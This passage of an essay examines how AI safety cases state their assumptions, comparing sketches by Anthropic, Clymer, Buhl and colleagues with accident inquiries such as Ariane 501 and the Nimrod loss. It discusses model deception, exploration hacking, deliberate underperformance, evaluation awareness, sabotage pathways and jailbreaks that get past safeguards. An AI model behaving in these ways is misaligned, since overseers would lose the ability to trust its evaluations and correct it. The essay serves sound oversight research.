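The template has also become less widely applicable, because an inability argument works only while the model lacks the capability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) therefore pairs it with a second form of safety case, based on safeguards, for models that have dangerous capabilities. AISI expected this change, and expected safeguards arguments to still contain some claims about inability. The template remains useful for models well below a threshold and as one part of a larger argument.

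### Two of Anthropic's sketches

Anthropic published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* in 2024. ASL-4 was a planned level on the company's scale of AI Safety Levels, but the company had not yet defined it. Anthropic asked how developers could argue that a model was safe once they could no longer rule out that it would sabotage its own tests. It concluded that none of the three sketches fully succeeded. One is a control protocol, meant to limit the harm a hostile model could do. The other two show how much it matters whether authors label their assumptions.

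In the interpretability sketch, developers look for "features", patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to concepts such as deception. They monitor these features while the model runs and end the session if a dangerous one becomes active. The argument's premises are scattered through the description of the method and a list of eight limitations, and Anthropic labels none of them as assumptions. One limitation is that the approach probably works only if a consistent set of features explains the model's reasoning well, and Anthropic does not know how far this is true. This premise is load-bearing because monitoring features cannot detect reasoning that takes place outside them. A reader who skipped the limitations would not learn that the premise was in doubt.

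In the incentives sketch, developers test whether a common kind of training, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, makes the model deceptive. They give the model a private scratchpad and adjust the model so that it initially deceives between 10% and 90% of the time. They then check whether deceptive answers earn more reward than honest ones and whether deception becomes more common. In the hypothetical results, honest answers earn more reward and deception declines.

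Anthropic lists three background assumptions before describing the experiment:

- **A3.1:** the model was not coherently deceptive before this training, when given the prompts it will face in use;
- **A3.2:** if the training rewards hidden deceptive reasoning, it also rewards deceptive reasoning in the scratchpad;
- **A3.3:** any change in the training that makes the model more deceptive in use also makes it more deceptive during training.

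It then cites each assumption by number at the step that depends on it. A reader who rejects A3.3 can see that the experiment would still describe the training but no longer support a conclusion about the model in use. Anthropic says the assumptions are not watertight, and that a full safety case would ideally justify or demonstrate each one.

The list omits the assumption that the scratchpad reflects how the model actually reasons. The result depends on this assumption because the developers measure deception by reading the scratchpad. Anthropic raises this only under the sketch's limitations, where it adds that adjusting the initial rate of deception might make the scratchpad unfaithful.

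Anthropic has changed its policy since these sketches. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a main section on Risk Reports and covers the safety levels in an appendix. The sketches are therefore a poor guide to what the company now promises, though later arguments depend on many of the same premises.

### Assumptions that may be false

A safety argument can still hold when one of its assumptions is false, provided the error makes the risk look larger than it is. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) relies on this idea. Its hypothetical model could help novices cause large-scale harm, so the developer has to argue that its safeguards prevent this. The developer hires a red team to get past the safeguards, measures how long they take, and converts the delay into an estimate of risk.

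In simplified form, the annual risk is

a × D × P

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, and P is the average chance of success, given how long novices are willing to keep trying. The uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant. Safeguards affect P by slowing attackers down. For example, suppose a novice needs 30 days to make 300 useful requests of an unprotected assistant, and evading the safeguards adds 60 days. The novice's chance of success after 90 days with the protected assistant is then the same as after 30 days with the unprotected one.

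Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind this model. They say some are false, but that developers can make all of them conservative. This is often reasonable. One assumption, for instance, is that a novice benefits from only a fixed number of requests a day, and the developer can set that number high.

It is harder to see how to make Assumption 4 conservative. It states that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 novices a year attempt an attack, and that their average chance of success is 0.1% without the assistant and 0.12% with it. The uplift is 0.02 successful attacks a year. Now suppose that the assistant also encourages more people to try, so that there are 130 attempts. The uplift becomes

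130 × 0.12% − 100 × 0.1% = 0.056

or almost three times as much. A developer with a limit of 0.05 would have exceeded it without any change in the red team's results. In this example Assumption 4 is load-bearing, but it appears in the list with the same prominence as the other five.

Three more assumptions support a simulation of what happens if someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a simple method for getting past all the safeguards. In the example, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit, and the developer promises to respond within one month. One of these assumptions is that the jailbreak does not change how often people attempt attacks. This seems optimistic, since publicity about a working method could attract new attackers and shorten the three months.

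Clymer and colleagues connect each list to the safety case through a claim that its assumptions are conservative. The only evidence they give for either claim is "expert assessment". They acknowledge that the model is a toy with very uncertain inputs, and advise caution wherever a safety case is sensitive to the model's details. Readers could better judge where that caution matters if each entry included its break-even point, such as the number of extra attempts that would take the risk over the limit.

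### Blank boxes in the debate sketch

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that can do research its developers find hard to check. During training, two AI systems debate an answer and a simulated human judge picks the winner. The developers hope honesty becomes the best way to win. The model then does AI research in an isolated data centre, in runs of perhaps 12 hours, while training continues.

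The safety argument is that training teaches the model to play the game well, that good players rarely give wrong answers, that errors stay rare in use, and that a small number of errors cannot cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues list three key assumptions in their introduction:

- the model does not avoid successful strategies during training in order to stop the developers from reinforcing them, which is called exploration hacking;
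- a debater cannot win with a false argument whose flaw is too hard for either side to find;
- human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough.

They acknowledge that these assumptions have little support. They say that nobody knows how to rule out exploration hacking, and offer six early ideas. They also leave two evidence boxes blank in the diagram of their argument. One is for the claim that small errors in the debate's inputs would not change its outcome. The other is for the claim that exploration hacking is the main way training could go wrong, which they call "mostly a hunch". The blank boxes make clear which claims nobody has demonstrated, including the hunch, which is missing from the introduction's list of key assumptions.

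Another premise outside the list is that the model cannot carry progress towards sabotage past the data centre reset that developers perform after every run. Suppose, for illustration, that successful sabotage takes 50 harmful actions, and that a run consists of 10,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1%. If every error were harmful, one run would produce about 10 harmful actions, and five runs would be enough if the model could carry its progress past each reset. Buhl and colleagues record this possibility as a defeater, and mention the resets as one reason to consider the deployment low-stakes.

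### The lists compared

The counts below include a statement only if the authors call it an assumption of the argument and give it its own entry in a list or diagram. They exclude defeaters, limitations and premises that appear only in ordinary text. If assumptions mentioned in passing were included, the debate sketch would have five, because Buhl and colleagues also mention a low-stakes assumption and a stability assumption. The table leaves out Anthropic's control sketch.

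| Sketch | Stated assumptions | Where they appear | Ranked? | Owner or test? | What the authors call unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber inability (Goemans and colleagues) | 3 | Side-claims in the argument | No | Neither | Whether the risk analysis is complete; how to measure human attackers' skill; which defeaters matter most |
| ASL-4 interpretability (Anthropic) | 0 | Premises are in the method and limitations | No | No owner; experiments check some unlabelled premises | Whether features explain reasoning; missing features; realism of the test models |
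| ASL-4 incentives (Anthropic) | 3 | A separate section before the experiment | No | No owner; a possible test for A3.3 | Justification for all three; whether the scratchpad is faithful |
| Misuse safeguards (Clymer and colleagues) | 9 | Two numbered lists, cited in the safety case | No | No owner; expert assessment only | Fast-moving threats; uncertain inputs; how to avoid excessive caution |
| Debate (Buhl and colleagues) | 3 | Introduction | Called "key", but not ranked | No owner; ideas for tests | Exploration hacking; systematic human error; high-stakes uses |

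The number of stated assumptions is a poor measure of how much an argument assumes. The interpretability sketch states the fewest, but it depends on several premises that Anthropic itself doubts. A regulator who rewarded short lists would encourage developers to move their assumptions into the limitations section.

No assumption in any of the sketches has an owner, which is understandable because the models are hypothetical and have no staff responsible for them. A company that copied one of these lists into a real safety case would still have to assign an owner to each assumption to turn the list into a register.

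### Four premises that recur

**Testing draws out the model's full ability.** Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving their prompts, tools and extra training until further work yields little. Anthropic's sketches include similar precautions. Records of this work show how much effort testers made, but not how much ability they missed. That mattered less when models scored far below the thresholds, because even a large underestimate could still have left them below. By 2025 the gap had narrowed. Clymer and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that several evaluations put its models close to its high-risk threshold, and note that Anthropic had activated stronger safeguards for its latest model. AISI argues that confidence in an inability argument should fall as results approach a threshold. The same testing effort therefore supports a weaker conclusion than it did in 2024.

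**The model does not underperform on purpose.** Goemans and colleagues thought that 2024 models were very unlikely to be capable of this. In May 2025 Clymer and colleagues still considered models unable to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. They also thought that a model with harmful goals was unlikely to want to help novices cause this kind of harm. This narrower argument does not apply to sabotage. In February 2026 Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 devoted a section to the claim that the model could not undermine the company's tests of its alignment. The section covers the model's limited reliability on complex tasks and its "evaluation awareness", the ability to tell that it is being tested. Evidence of unreliability may support the assumption for one model, but it weakens as models improve, so a developer would have to renew it for each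 release.

**The list of threats is complete.** Goemans and colleagues describe doubt about completeness as perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases. The sketches mostly rely on expert judgement to address it. Anthropic considered three kinds of sabotage in its 2024 sketches. Its 2026 report on Opus 4.6 covers eight pathways, including poisoning the training data of future models and influencing decisions inside major governments. The categories are not directly comparable, since some of the 2024 ones are broader. Even so, the longer list does not establish that no pathway is missing. Anthropic is more careful in its February 2026 Risk Report, where it says that it focuses on a small number of especially salient catastrophic risks, so readers can dispute what it left out.

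**Conditions after release match those tested.** This is the premise that authors have done most to replace with monitoring. Clymer and colleagues would keep the red team working after release and let it buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a real attacker might. Buhl and colleagues would keep training the model during deployment. Both approaches depend on having time to respond, and both sketches exclude cases in which harm comes too quickly or from very few actions. There is some evidence against a close match. A heading in the Opus 4.6 report refers to "limited context-dependent misalignment", so Anthropic evidently accepts that the model's behaviour varies somewhat with its circumstances. Feakins and colleagues object more generally that work on AI safety cases gives too little attention to a system's whole life cycle. This criticism applies more to the cyber template than to Clymer and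 colleagues, who evaluate safeguards continuously.

### Risk reports on real models

Since 2025 Anthropic has published risk reports, in which it assesses the dangers from its own models. They are the best place to see whether a company defending a real model states its assumptions as openly as safety case sketches do.

The reports improve on the sketches in some respects. The Opus 4.6 report presents the model's inability to undermine the company's tests as a claim that needs evidence. In 2024 Anthropic only stipulated, as a precaution, that developers would avoid training a model on the measurements planned for its safety case. The 2026 report has a section arguing that the risk of such contamination is low. According to METR, Anthropic also names the mitigating factors for each of the eight pathways and estimates the strength of each factor. None of the five sketches grades its supporting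 points this way.

The reports are less helpful for finding out what the company has not shown. The section headings in the Opus 4.6 report state conclusions, such as "Little significant contamination or Goodhart's Law risk". Unlike Anthropic's A3.1 to A3.3, they do not separate supported premises from unsupported ones. In its review of the 2025 pilot report, METR (2025) says it asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming certain assumptions that METR expected to be load-bearing. The completed checklist was close to an assumption list, but METR could not publish the answers.

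Redaction causes a similar problem. The contents page of the February 2026 Risk Report lists one appendix only as redacted. There may be good security reasons for this, but outsiders cannot tell whether the appendix contains a premise, let alone challenge it. The reports can also change after release. METR reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report and expected Anthropic to update the public text to resemble the later one. A register with dated entries would let readers see which premises had changed.

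Length is another obstacle. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is 186 pages long. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praises the company for volunteering a good deal of new and sometimes alarming information. But a company can disclose bad news without saying which statements its conclusion depends on, and a separate list of those statements would save readers of such a long document a lot of searching.

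Companies also have less reason than researchers to publish such a list. Buhl and colleagues lost nothing by leaving an evidence box blank, because their model was hypothetical. A company that left the same box blank in a report on a model already in use would have to explain why it had released the model.

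## The case against relying on assumption lists

Even a willing company can publish only the assumptions it has noticed. Sceptics also argue that people fill in compulsory lists without thinking, that a company can obey a listing rule and still hide a weak premise, and that listing an assumption shifts responsibility for it to the reader. Most of the critics cited here object to safety cases as a whole, so their arguments apply to assumption lists only by extension.

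### Authors can list only what they notice

Critics say that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook evidence against it. Hawkins, who defends safety cases, traces this complaint to papers such as Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), and thinks Leveson is probably the most prominent critic of safety cases. A safety case states its conclusion first, so an engineer who has to show that an insulin pump is safe will naturally ask what supports that claim. The engineer would ask different questions, and probably find different problems, if the task were to work out how the pump might kill somebody.

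If Leveson is right, a list of assumptions has the same defect as the argument it accompanies, because the same people write both in the same frame of mind. The pump's engineers might well list "the hazard log is complete" as an assumption, but they would have no particular reason to doubt it, and allergic reactions would still be missing from the log.

Leveson prefers rules that prescribe how engineers must analyse a system. Les Chambers, who had written a safety case for an underground railway's environmental control system, objected in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a 2014 thread on a system safety mailing list. He argued that under any regime a developer makes statements and offers evidence, and can be selective about the facts. Leveson answered that a required process avoids this bias because engineers do not choose which information to give the regulator. In another thread on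 the list, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin wrote that he knew companies that presented the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and that he saw no systematic bias among the assessors.

Leveson has a point that a compulsory hazard analysis makes engineers look for ways the system could fail. But a regulator can require both that analysis and a list of assumptions. The standards on Chambers's railway project prescribed both the engineering process and the safety case.

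Supporters of safety cases mostly concede the risk of confirmation bias. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the risk credible, though they reject some other criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), Hobbs cites research that found it extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of the bias.

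Hawkins's answer is to have engineers treat each new level of the argument as a proposal and look for challenges to it before they build the next level. Some challenges contradict a claim directly, such as a past failure of a kind the engineers say cannot happen. Others only weaken the support for a claim, such as a discovery that the test equipment was faulty. Bloomfield and Rushby use defeaters for the same purpose.

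This should bring up assumptions that a single request for a list would miss, but it can still miss some, because most of the searching falls to people who expect the system to be safe. An assumption list is only as good as the search behind it, and a reader cannot easily tell from the list how thorough that search was.

### Filling in the form

Kelly, who did as much as anyone to spread safety cases, describes seven traps in how people use them in *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008). The Military Aviation Authority summarises these traps in its manual's chapter on common pitfalls. Several apply directly to lists and registers.

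Treating a safety case as a document is a trap, because a project can produce a safety case report without having a sound safety case, and the report may still reassure officials. Authors can also fall into a routine, working through a standard clause by clause or forcing new issues into a structure that a regulator accepted last time. Kelly thinks an organisation should worry when all the safety cases in a field start to look alike. He also warns against the "apologetic" safety case, which engineers write after they have finished the design. By then a redesign is too expensive, so they explain why each weakness is acceptable. Assumptions make this easier. For example, engineers can assume that staff will hear an alarm instead of fitting a louder one.

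Suppose an AI company's form asks for ten assumptions before each release, and a busy engineer copies the ten from the previous model and changes the name at the top. One is that the model cannot tell when it is being tested, which was a fair assumption about the old model but is false of the new one. The form is complete, but that entry may do more harm than a blank space would, because it suggests that somebody considered the question. The Military Aviation Authority similarly notes that claims which gloss over awkward details can discourage people from thinking further about a hazard.

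Updating a register also takes time that engineers could spend on work such as testing brakes. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which staff spend their days writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it safe.

Kelly's remedies are to start early enough to influence the design, to keep the safety case in use after approval, to analyse the particular system in depth, and to have reviewers with the skill to criticise the result. There is some evidence that preparing a safety case can make people think. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson, a consultant who had helped develop Britain's offshore safety case regime, quotes a 2003 literature review by the Vectra Group. It found good support for the view that the offshore rules improved how companies identified and controlled hazards.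 For some organisations, the assessment was the first time they had thought about their operations in such a structured way. But that benefit comes from the first assessment, and Kelly's worry about routine applies more to later ones.

The proponents' reply also has a weakness, which one of them acknowledged. A contributor to *Measurement + Control*, a third thread on the mailing list, believed that writing down the reasons for thinking a system safe helps to combat bias, but wished that fewer companies applied such standards in retrospect. The contributor admitted that "that's not proper use of safety cases" becomes a weaker defence the more it is repeated. The possibility of using a register well is little help if most companies would use it badly.

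### Complying while concealing

The discussion so far has assumed that people who write safety cases are honest. Leveson reported in 2014 that some American companies were promoting safety cases as a way to avoid detailed procedural rules. They seemed to think they could write whatever they liked and save the cost of a rigorous hazard analysis. Her evidence was the calls she was getting from officials, engineers and company lawyers, so it does not show how common the attitude was. Chambers, in the same thread, thought safety engineers could learn from computer security, where people assume dishonesty is normal. He mentioned a rule of thumb that a tenth of people will never commit a crime, a tenth do so for a living, and the rest are opportunists. A rule requiring companies to list their assumptions has to work on this last group.

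An author who wants approval can hide a weak premise without leaving it out, most simply by listing it among many others. A reviewer with 40 hours to check a register of 400 entries has six minutes for each. Ladkin writes that when an argument runs to hundreds of pages, makes many implicit and explicit assumptions, and uses mathematics that its reader only half understands, believing the conclusion is close to an act of faith.

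Vague wording is another method. Take the earlier example of a company that claims its model succeeds at fewer than 10% of a certain kind of cyberattack, because the model failed all 60 test tasks. The claim depends on how well the testers drew out the model's ability, which is known as elicitation. The company could record this assumption in either of two ways:

- **Evasive:** "Capability elicitation was broadly in line with industry practice and is considered adequate for reasonably foreseeable uses within the scope of this assessment."
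- **Testable:** "A skilled outside team with 200 hours and permission to retrain the model would solve at most one of the 60 tasks. Our own team spent 40 hours, did no retraining and solved none. The head of evaluations owns this assumption and will withdraw the safety claim if any team solves two."

The limit of one task follows from the company's threshold. With one success in 60, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 7.7%. With two successes, it is just over 10%, so the company can no longer make its claim.

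Suppose a hobbyist retrains the model and solves 20 of the tasks. The testable entry is then false and a named person has to act, but the evasive entry can still be defended, because industry practice may not include retraining, the hobbyist's use may not have been "reasonably foreseeable", and nobody knows who considered the elicitation adequate. Yet both entries satisfy a rule that only requires companies to list their assumptions. The evasive one is also shorter, sounds more professional, and doesn't reveal to competitors or journalists how little testing the company did.

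The phrase "within the scope of this assessment" is a third place where an assumption can be hidden. It may refer to a page that excludes retrained models. The company is then assuming either that nobody will retrain the model or that retraining will not matter, but it has presented this assumption as a limit on scope, and every sentence in the document could still be true.

Proponents can answer that an evasive entry at least gives reviewers something to send back. A stricter rule would also help, such as one requiring authors to state what observation would prove each entry false, rank the entries, and treat each exclusion from scope as an assumption. Authors could still game such a rule by giving the outside team 5 hours instead of 200, but others could see the figure and criticise it.

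All this depends on a reviewer with the time, skill and authority to object. Kelly lists a shortage of such people among his traps, and Leveson doubted that the US government would ever pay for enough of them. Wilkinson agrees that confirmation bias is a real danger, and says this is why the British and Australian offshore regimes put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge by the regulator. He thinks regulators in those countries have had somewhat higher status and pay than their American counterparts. A rule requiring assumption lists that works in the North Sea might therefore be much less effective in a country or industry without a strong regulator.

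### Passing the problem to the reader

Listing an assumption can also change who gets blamed when it fails. The Military Aviation Authority says that an accepted safety case is valid only if people using the system follow the procedures and mitigations it records. This is reasonable, since nobody can vouch for a pump that a hospital never services, but it also lets a manufacturer protect its argument by assuming that everyone else behaves well. For example, the manufacturer might state on page 212 that the hospital services the pump every twelve months. If a neglected pump then harms a patient, the manufacturer can respond that the safety case did not cover neglected pumps and that the hospital had the document.

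The temptation is greater for an AI company, because it has many customers and knows little about them. Assuming that "customers review each of the agent's actions before it takes effect" would make many safety arguments easier, but the assumption would often be false, because people buy AI agents to avoid reviewing each action. Blame can also shift to a regulator. If the regulator approves a safety case that discloses weak elicitation, and the model later proves dangerous, the company can say that the regulator knew about the weakness.

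Supporters of safety cases think the practice does the opposite. Kelly describes the change from prescriptive codes as putting responsibility back onto developers and operators, and Wilkinson says the offshore rules made companies take on much more of it than before. Neither point fully answers the objection, which concerns how responsibility is divided between the developer and everyone else. A better reply is that leaving the assumption unstated would give the hospital the same neglected pump and no warning.

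In Hawkins's method, engineers make the division explicit by marking each place where the design argument relies on how people operate the system and linking it to a separate operational argument. The operators can then concentrate on the claims that concern them. The hospital would have to support the servicing claim with its own evidence, and if it could not, the gap would show before anyone was hurt. This works when the other party has agreed to the task and is able to do it. Nobody can agree on behalf of millions of chatbot users, so the developer should remain the owner of assumptions about their behaviour and do the monitoring.

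### Critics of AI safety cases

Some AI safety researchers have independently come to share Leveson's worry. Feakins and colleagues discuss Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases would have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. They also discuss Bowen and colleagues, who treat a safety case as a single document that confirms a system is safe, after which "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues call this a questionable reading of defence practice, where safety evaluation continues until the equipment leaves service, but they suspect that existing work on AI safety cases encouraged it.

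Their own complaint is mostly about timing. They say that AI safety cases tend to justify a model at release, by arguing that the developer tested it and could not find a problem. Aircraft engineers instead argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because they made decisions throughout its development that reduced the danger. A test of how its propellers withstand bird strikes is only one step in that argument. An assumption list drawn up at release has the same limitation as these AI safety cases. It can record that the model may have learned about weapons from its training data, but by then it is too late to choose different data.

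Feakins and colleagues also question AI developers' appeal to older industries. Papers on AI safety cases justify the method partly by its use in nuclear power and aviation. That justification fails if developers adopt the name without the techniques that made the method work. The same applies to assumption lists. A list in an AI company's report may look like nuclear practice, but British nuclear operators must turn some of their assumptions into operating rules and follow them.

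Feakins and colleagues recommend hazard logs, arguments that cover development as well as release, and a "risk owner" who decides whether to accept a remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Their criticism applies to a list that a company first compiles when it is ready to release the model, not to registers in general.

### Two questions of fact

Accident rates are unlikely to settle the wider dispute over safety cases. Leveson wrote in 2011 that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gives no source and that North Sea data do not support her claim. Leveson has since pointed out that Britain's good safety record predates safety cases by at least a century, and that SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, has an outstanding record without them. Wilkinson considers submarines a poor comparison, because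 one organisation runs a small number of similar vessels, while dozens of companies run oil platforms of very different designs. Both agree that rigorous studies are scarce. Major disasters are rare, and the effect of a safety case is hard to separate from the effects of everything else a company does.

Accident reports can often show whether the assumptions that led to past disasters were missing from the documents or were recorded and never tested. If they were missing, a rule requiring a list would have helped only by making somebody look harder. If they were recorded, another list would have added little, and the project instead needed a test, a date for it and a person responsible.

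The other question is whether reviewers act on what they read. In the *NYTimes* thread, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's view that regulators slip into the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should act as adversaries. Ladkin asked why, if so, the engineers who approve civil aircraft are not badly affected by the same problem. An experiment could test this by giving reviewers an argument with a known weak premise, listing the premise for only half of them, and counting how many in each group object. If both groups miss it equally often, a listing rule would take up authors' time without making anyone safer.

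## What accidents show about unrecorded and untested assumptions

Official inquiries into the failures of a rocket, an airliner, a military patrol aircraft and a nuclear power station show who knew what beforehand. In 2026, two AI companies also published accounts of tests that went wrong. In most of these cases, somebody responsible already knew about the assumption behind the failure, so recording it in a list would probably not have been enough to prevent the failure.

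### Ariane 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. Thirty seconds after lift-off it lost all guidance, then veered off course and broke up. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the loss to a number too large for the space the software allowed for it.

The rocket measured its movements with an inertial reference system, a unit with its own computer that engineers had taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The unit's software converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value stayed safely below that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value exceeded the limit. The conversion failed, and the unit shut down, as its specification required. A backup unit running the same software had failed in the same way a fraction of a second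 earlier.

The engineers had analysed the code and found seven variables at risk of this kind of conversion failure. They protected four but left three unprotected to limit the load on the computer, reasoning that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values small. Project partners at several contractual levels agreed to this. But the board found no reference to the justification in the source code, and concluded that the volume of documentation had "essentially obscured" the assumption from outside reviewers, though not deliberately.

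Nobody tested the assumption. The supplier tested the unit rigorously for environmental conditions, beyond what Ariane 5 needed, but never with Ariane 5's trajectory. The partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification. In 1992 the project also dropped a plan to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, partly because it considered them already fully qualified. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault. After the accident, investigators reproduced the fault in a simulation that used the actual trajectory.

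A register could have helped here. Engineers might have recorded that the velocity value stays below 32,767 during the first 40 seconds of flight, that the evidence comes from Ariane 4, and that the assumption's owner must recheck it if the trajectory changes. The owner would only have had to compare the new trajectory's velocity value with that limit. Only three variables were unprotected, so the critical entry would not have been lost among hundreds of others. A plain list of assumptions would have been less useful, because an outside reviewer who read "velocity values remain within limits" might not have asked which rocket the engineers meant.

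The board's recommendations, reprinted in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, told the project not only to identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values that equipment supplies, but also to check each one against the restrictions on using that equipment. The board wanted outside reviewers to consider the substance of arguments instead of confirming that checks had been done. It also wanted the project to give justification documents the same attention as code.

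The error was fatal because of a different assumption, that the backup unit would still work when a faulty unit shut itself down. This holds for random hardware faults, but a design error in software that both units share will disable both in the same conditions. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board blamed a culture of addressing only random hardware failures. The assumption was implicit in the rule that a faulty unit should shut down, and an engineer who shared that culture would have had little reason to write it down.

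An analysis on a University of Bielefeld site disputes the usual account and says the root cause was in systems engineering. The software function that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. Engineers had designed it to keep running on Ariane 4 so that launch crews could quickly restart a countdown halted in its last seconds, which they had done once, in 1989. If this analysis is right, a register entry about the size of a number would have dealt only with a symptom. It would have been better to ask whether Ariane 5 needed the function at all, which people don't do when compiling a list of numerical limits.

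### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail, and pushed the nose down when it should not have. Boeing's hazard assessment had assumed that pilots would recognise such a movement and respond correctly.

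The accident pilots did not respond as the assessment assumed. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reports that Robert Sumwalt, chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), said both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had relied on the assumption. So both knew of it, and it was part of the formal safety assessment.

Boeing had also tested its assumption about pilots, but under conditions that were too easy. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the NTSB explains that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser movement but not the alerts that a faulty sensor would trigger at the same time. The FAA's guidance made this easy to overlook because, according to the NTSB, it allowed manufacturers to make assumptions about pilots without clear instructions to consider the effect of several alerts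 at once.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a sensor fault moves the stabiliser once in a million flights, and one crew in 1,000 responds wrongly when the movement is the only problem. The fault then causes one accident in a billion flights. If several alarms are also sounding and one crew in four responds wrongly, the fault causes one accident in four million flights, 250 times as many, with the same aircraft and sensors.

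A useful register entry on pilot response would have specified the test conditions, for example that ordinary airline crews, without prior warning, will regain control within ten seconds while every alert that the fault triggers is active. A few days of simulator testing could have shown this to be false. An entry that said only "pilots will respond correctly" would have added nothing to what Boeing and the FAA already knew.

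The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), they included developing "robust tools and methods" for validating assumptions about how pilots handle dangerous failures, and revising FAA regulations and guidance to use them. The board also wanted Boeing to change the design, procedures or training where necessary to reduce the harm if pilots did not act as Boeing assumed. Dewar would call this a hedging action, because it would protect passengers even if better tests still failed to predict what frightened pilots do.

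The NTSB asked for similar reassessments of most other passenger aircraft, because the gap in the guidance was not specific to Boeing or MCAS. The board can only recommend such changes to the FAA, which writes the rules.

### Nimrod XV230

A Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Army Technology reports inquest evidence that fuel leaked into a dry bay, a compartment that should contain no fuel, and ignited on a hot air pipe. The aircraft's recently completed safety case had taken nearly four years to produce and cost over £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

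The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. His *Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his verdict that the actual safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish".

He attributed much of this to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. An author would be unlikely to list this belief as an assumption, because it was the conclusion the safety case was supposed to establish. But it still affected the work. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how staff dug out old design data and other historical documents to show that the aircraft was safe, when they should have been looking for gaps in its safety.

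Thirty years of flying is some evidence of safety, but weak evidence about rare hazards. Suppose a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a particular kind of fire. The rate of such fires could still be as high as about one per 100,000 hours (the 95% upper bound). Even this calculation assumes that the risk stays constant as the aircraft age. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) included "ignoring of age issues" among the faults of the Nimrod safety case.

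The fire hazard was on the project's list of hazards, which gave a status for each. Such a list is much of what supporters want from a register. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the review's executive summary, which says that BAE Systems, the contractor, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The Ministry of Defence's project team classed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft, H73, as "Tolerable", based on an assessment that an explosion was improbable.

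The project team did not know how much work BAE Systems had left unfinished. The Independent quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that the company "deliberately did not disclose to its customer the scale of the hazard". He also held the ministry substantially responsible for the failure of the safety case.

Another register of the same kind would therefore have changed little. The ministry needed a rule that nobody could approve the safety case while a potentially catastrophic hazard was open, and that nobody could close such a hazard without evidence from someone independent of the contractor. Even that rule would have depended on a reviewer who doubted that the aircraft was safe, because a project under enough pressure to finish can comply with a rule against open entries by closing them on poor grounds.

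Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases". The new name would at least direct attention to what might go wrong, as Leveson's preferred approach is meant to do. He also complained that safety cases were too long, obscurely worded, routinely outsourced and written with too little input from the people who operated the aircraft. In a statement at the time, he noted that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and a new structure of duty holders. Today's rule that each military aircraft's safety case must have a single owner is part of that system.

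### Fukushima Daiichi

The tsunami that struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in March 2011 was about 14 metres high. The plant was prepared for waves of up to 5.7 metres, according to World Nuclear News' *Fukushima faced 14-metre tsunami*. The assumption that no larger wave would arrive was written down with a specific height, and both the operator and the regulator knew about it.

TEPCO, the operator, gives the Fukushima plant's design tsunami height as 5.4 to 6.1 metres above a reference level, based on a 2002 evaluation method. Also in 2002, Japan's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a national research body, said that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along a long stretch of the trench off Japan's east coast. A large tsunami could therefore start closer to Fukushima than the historical record suggested.

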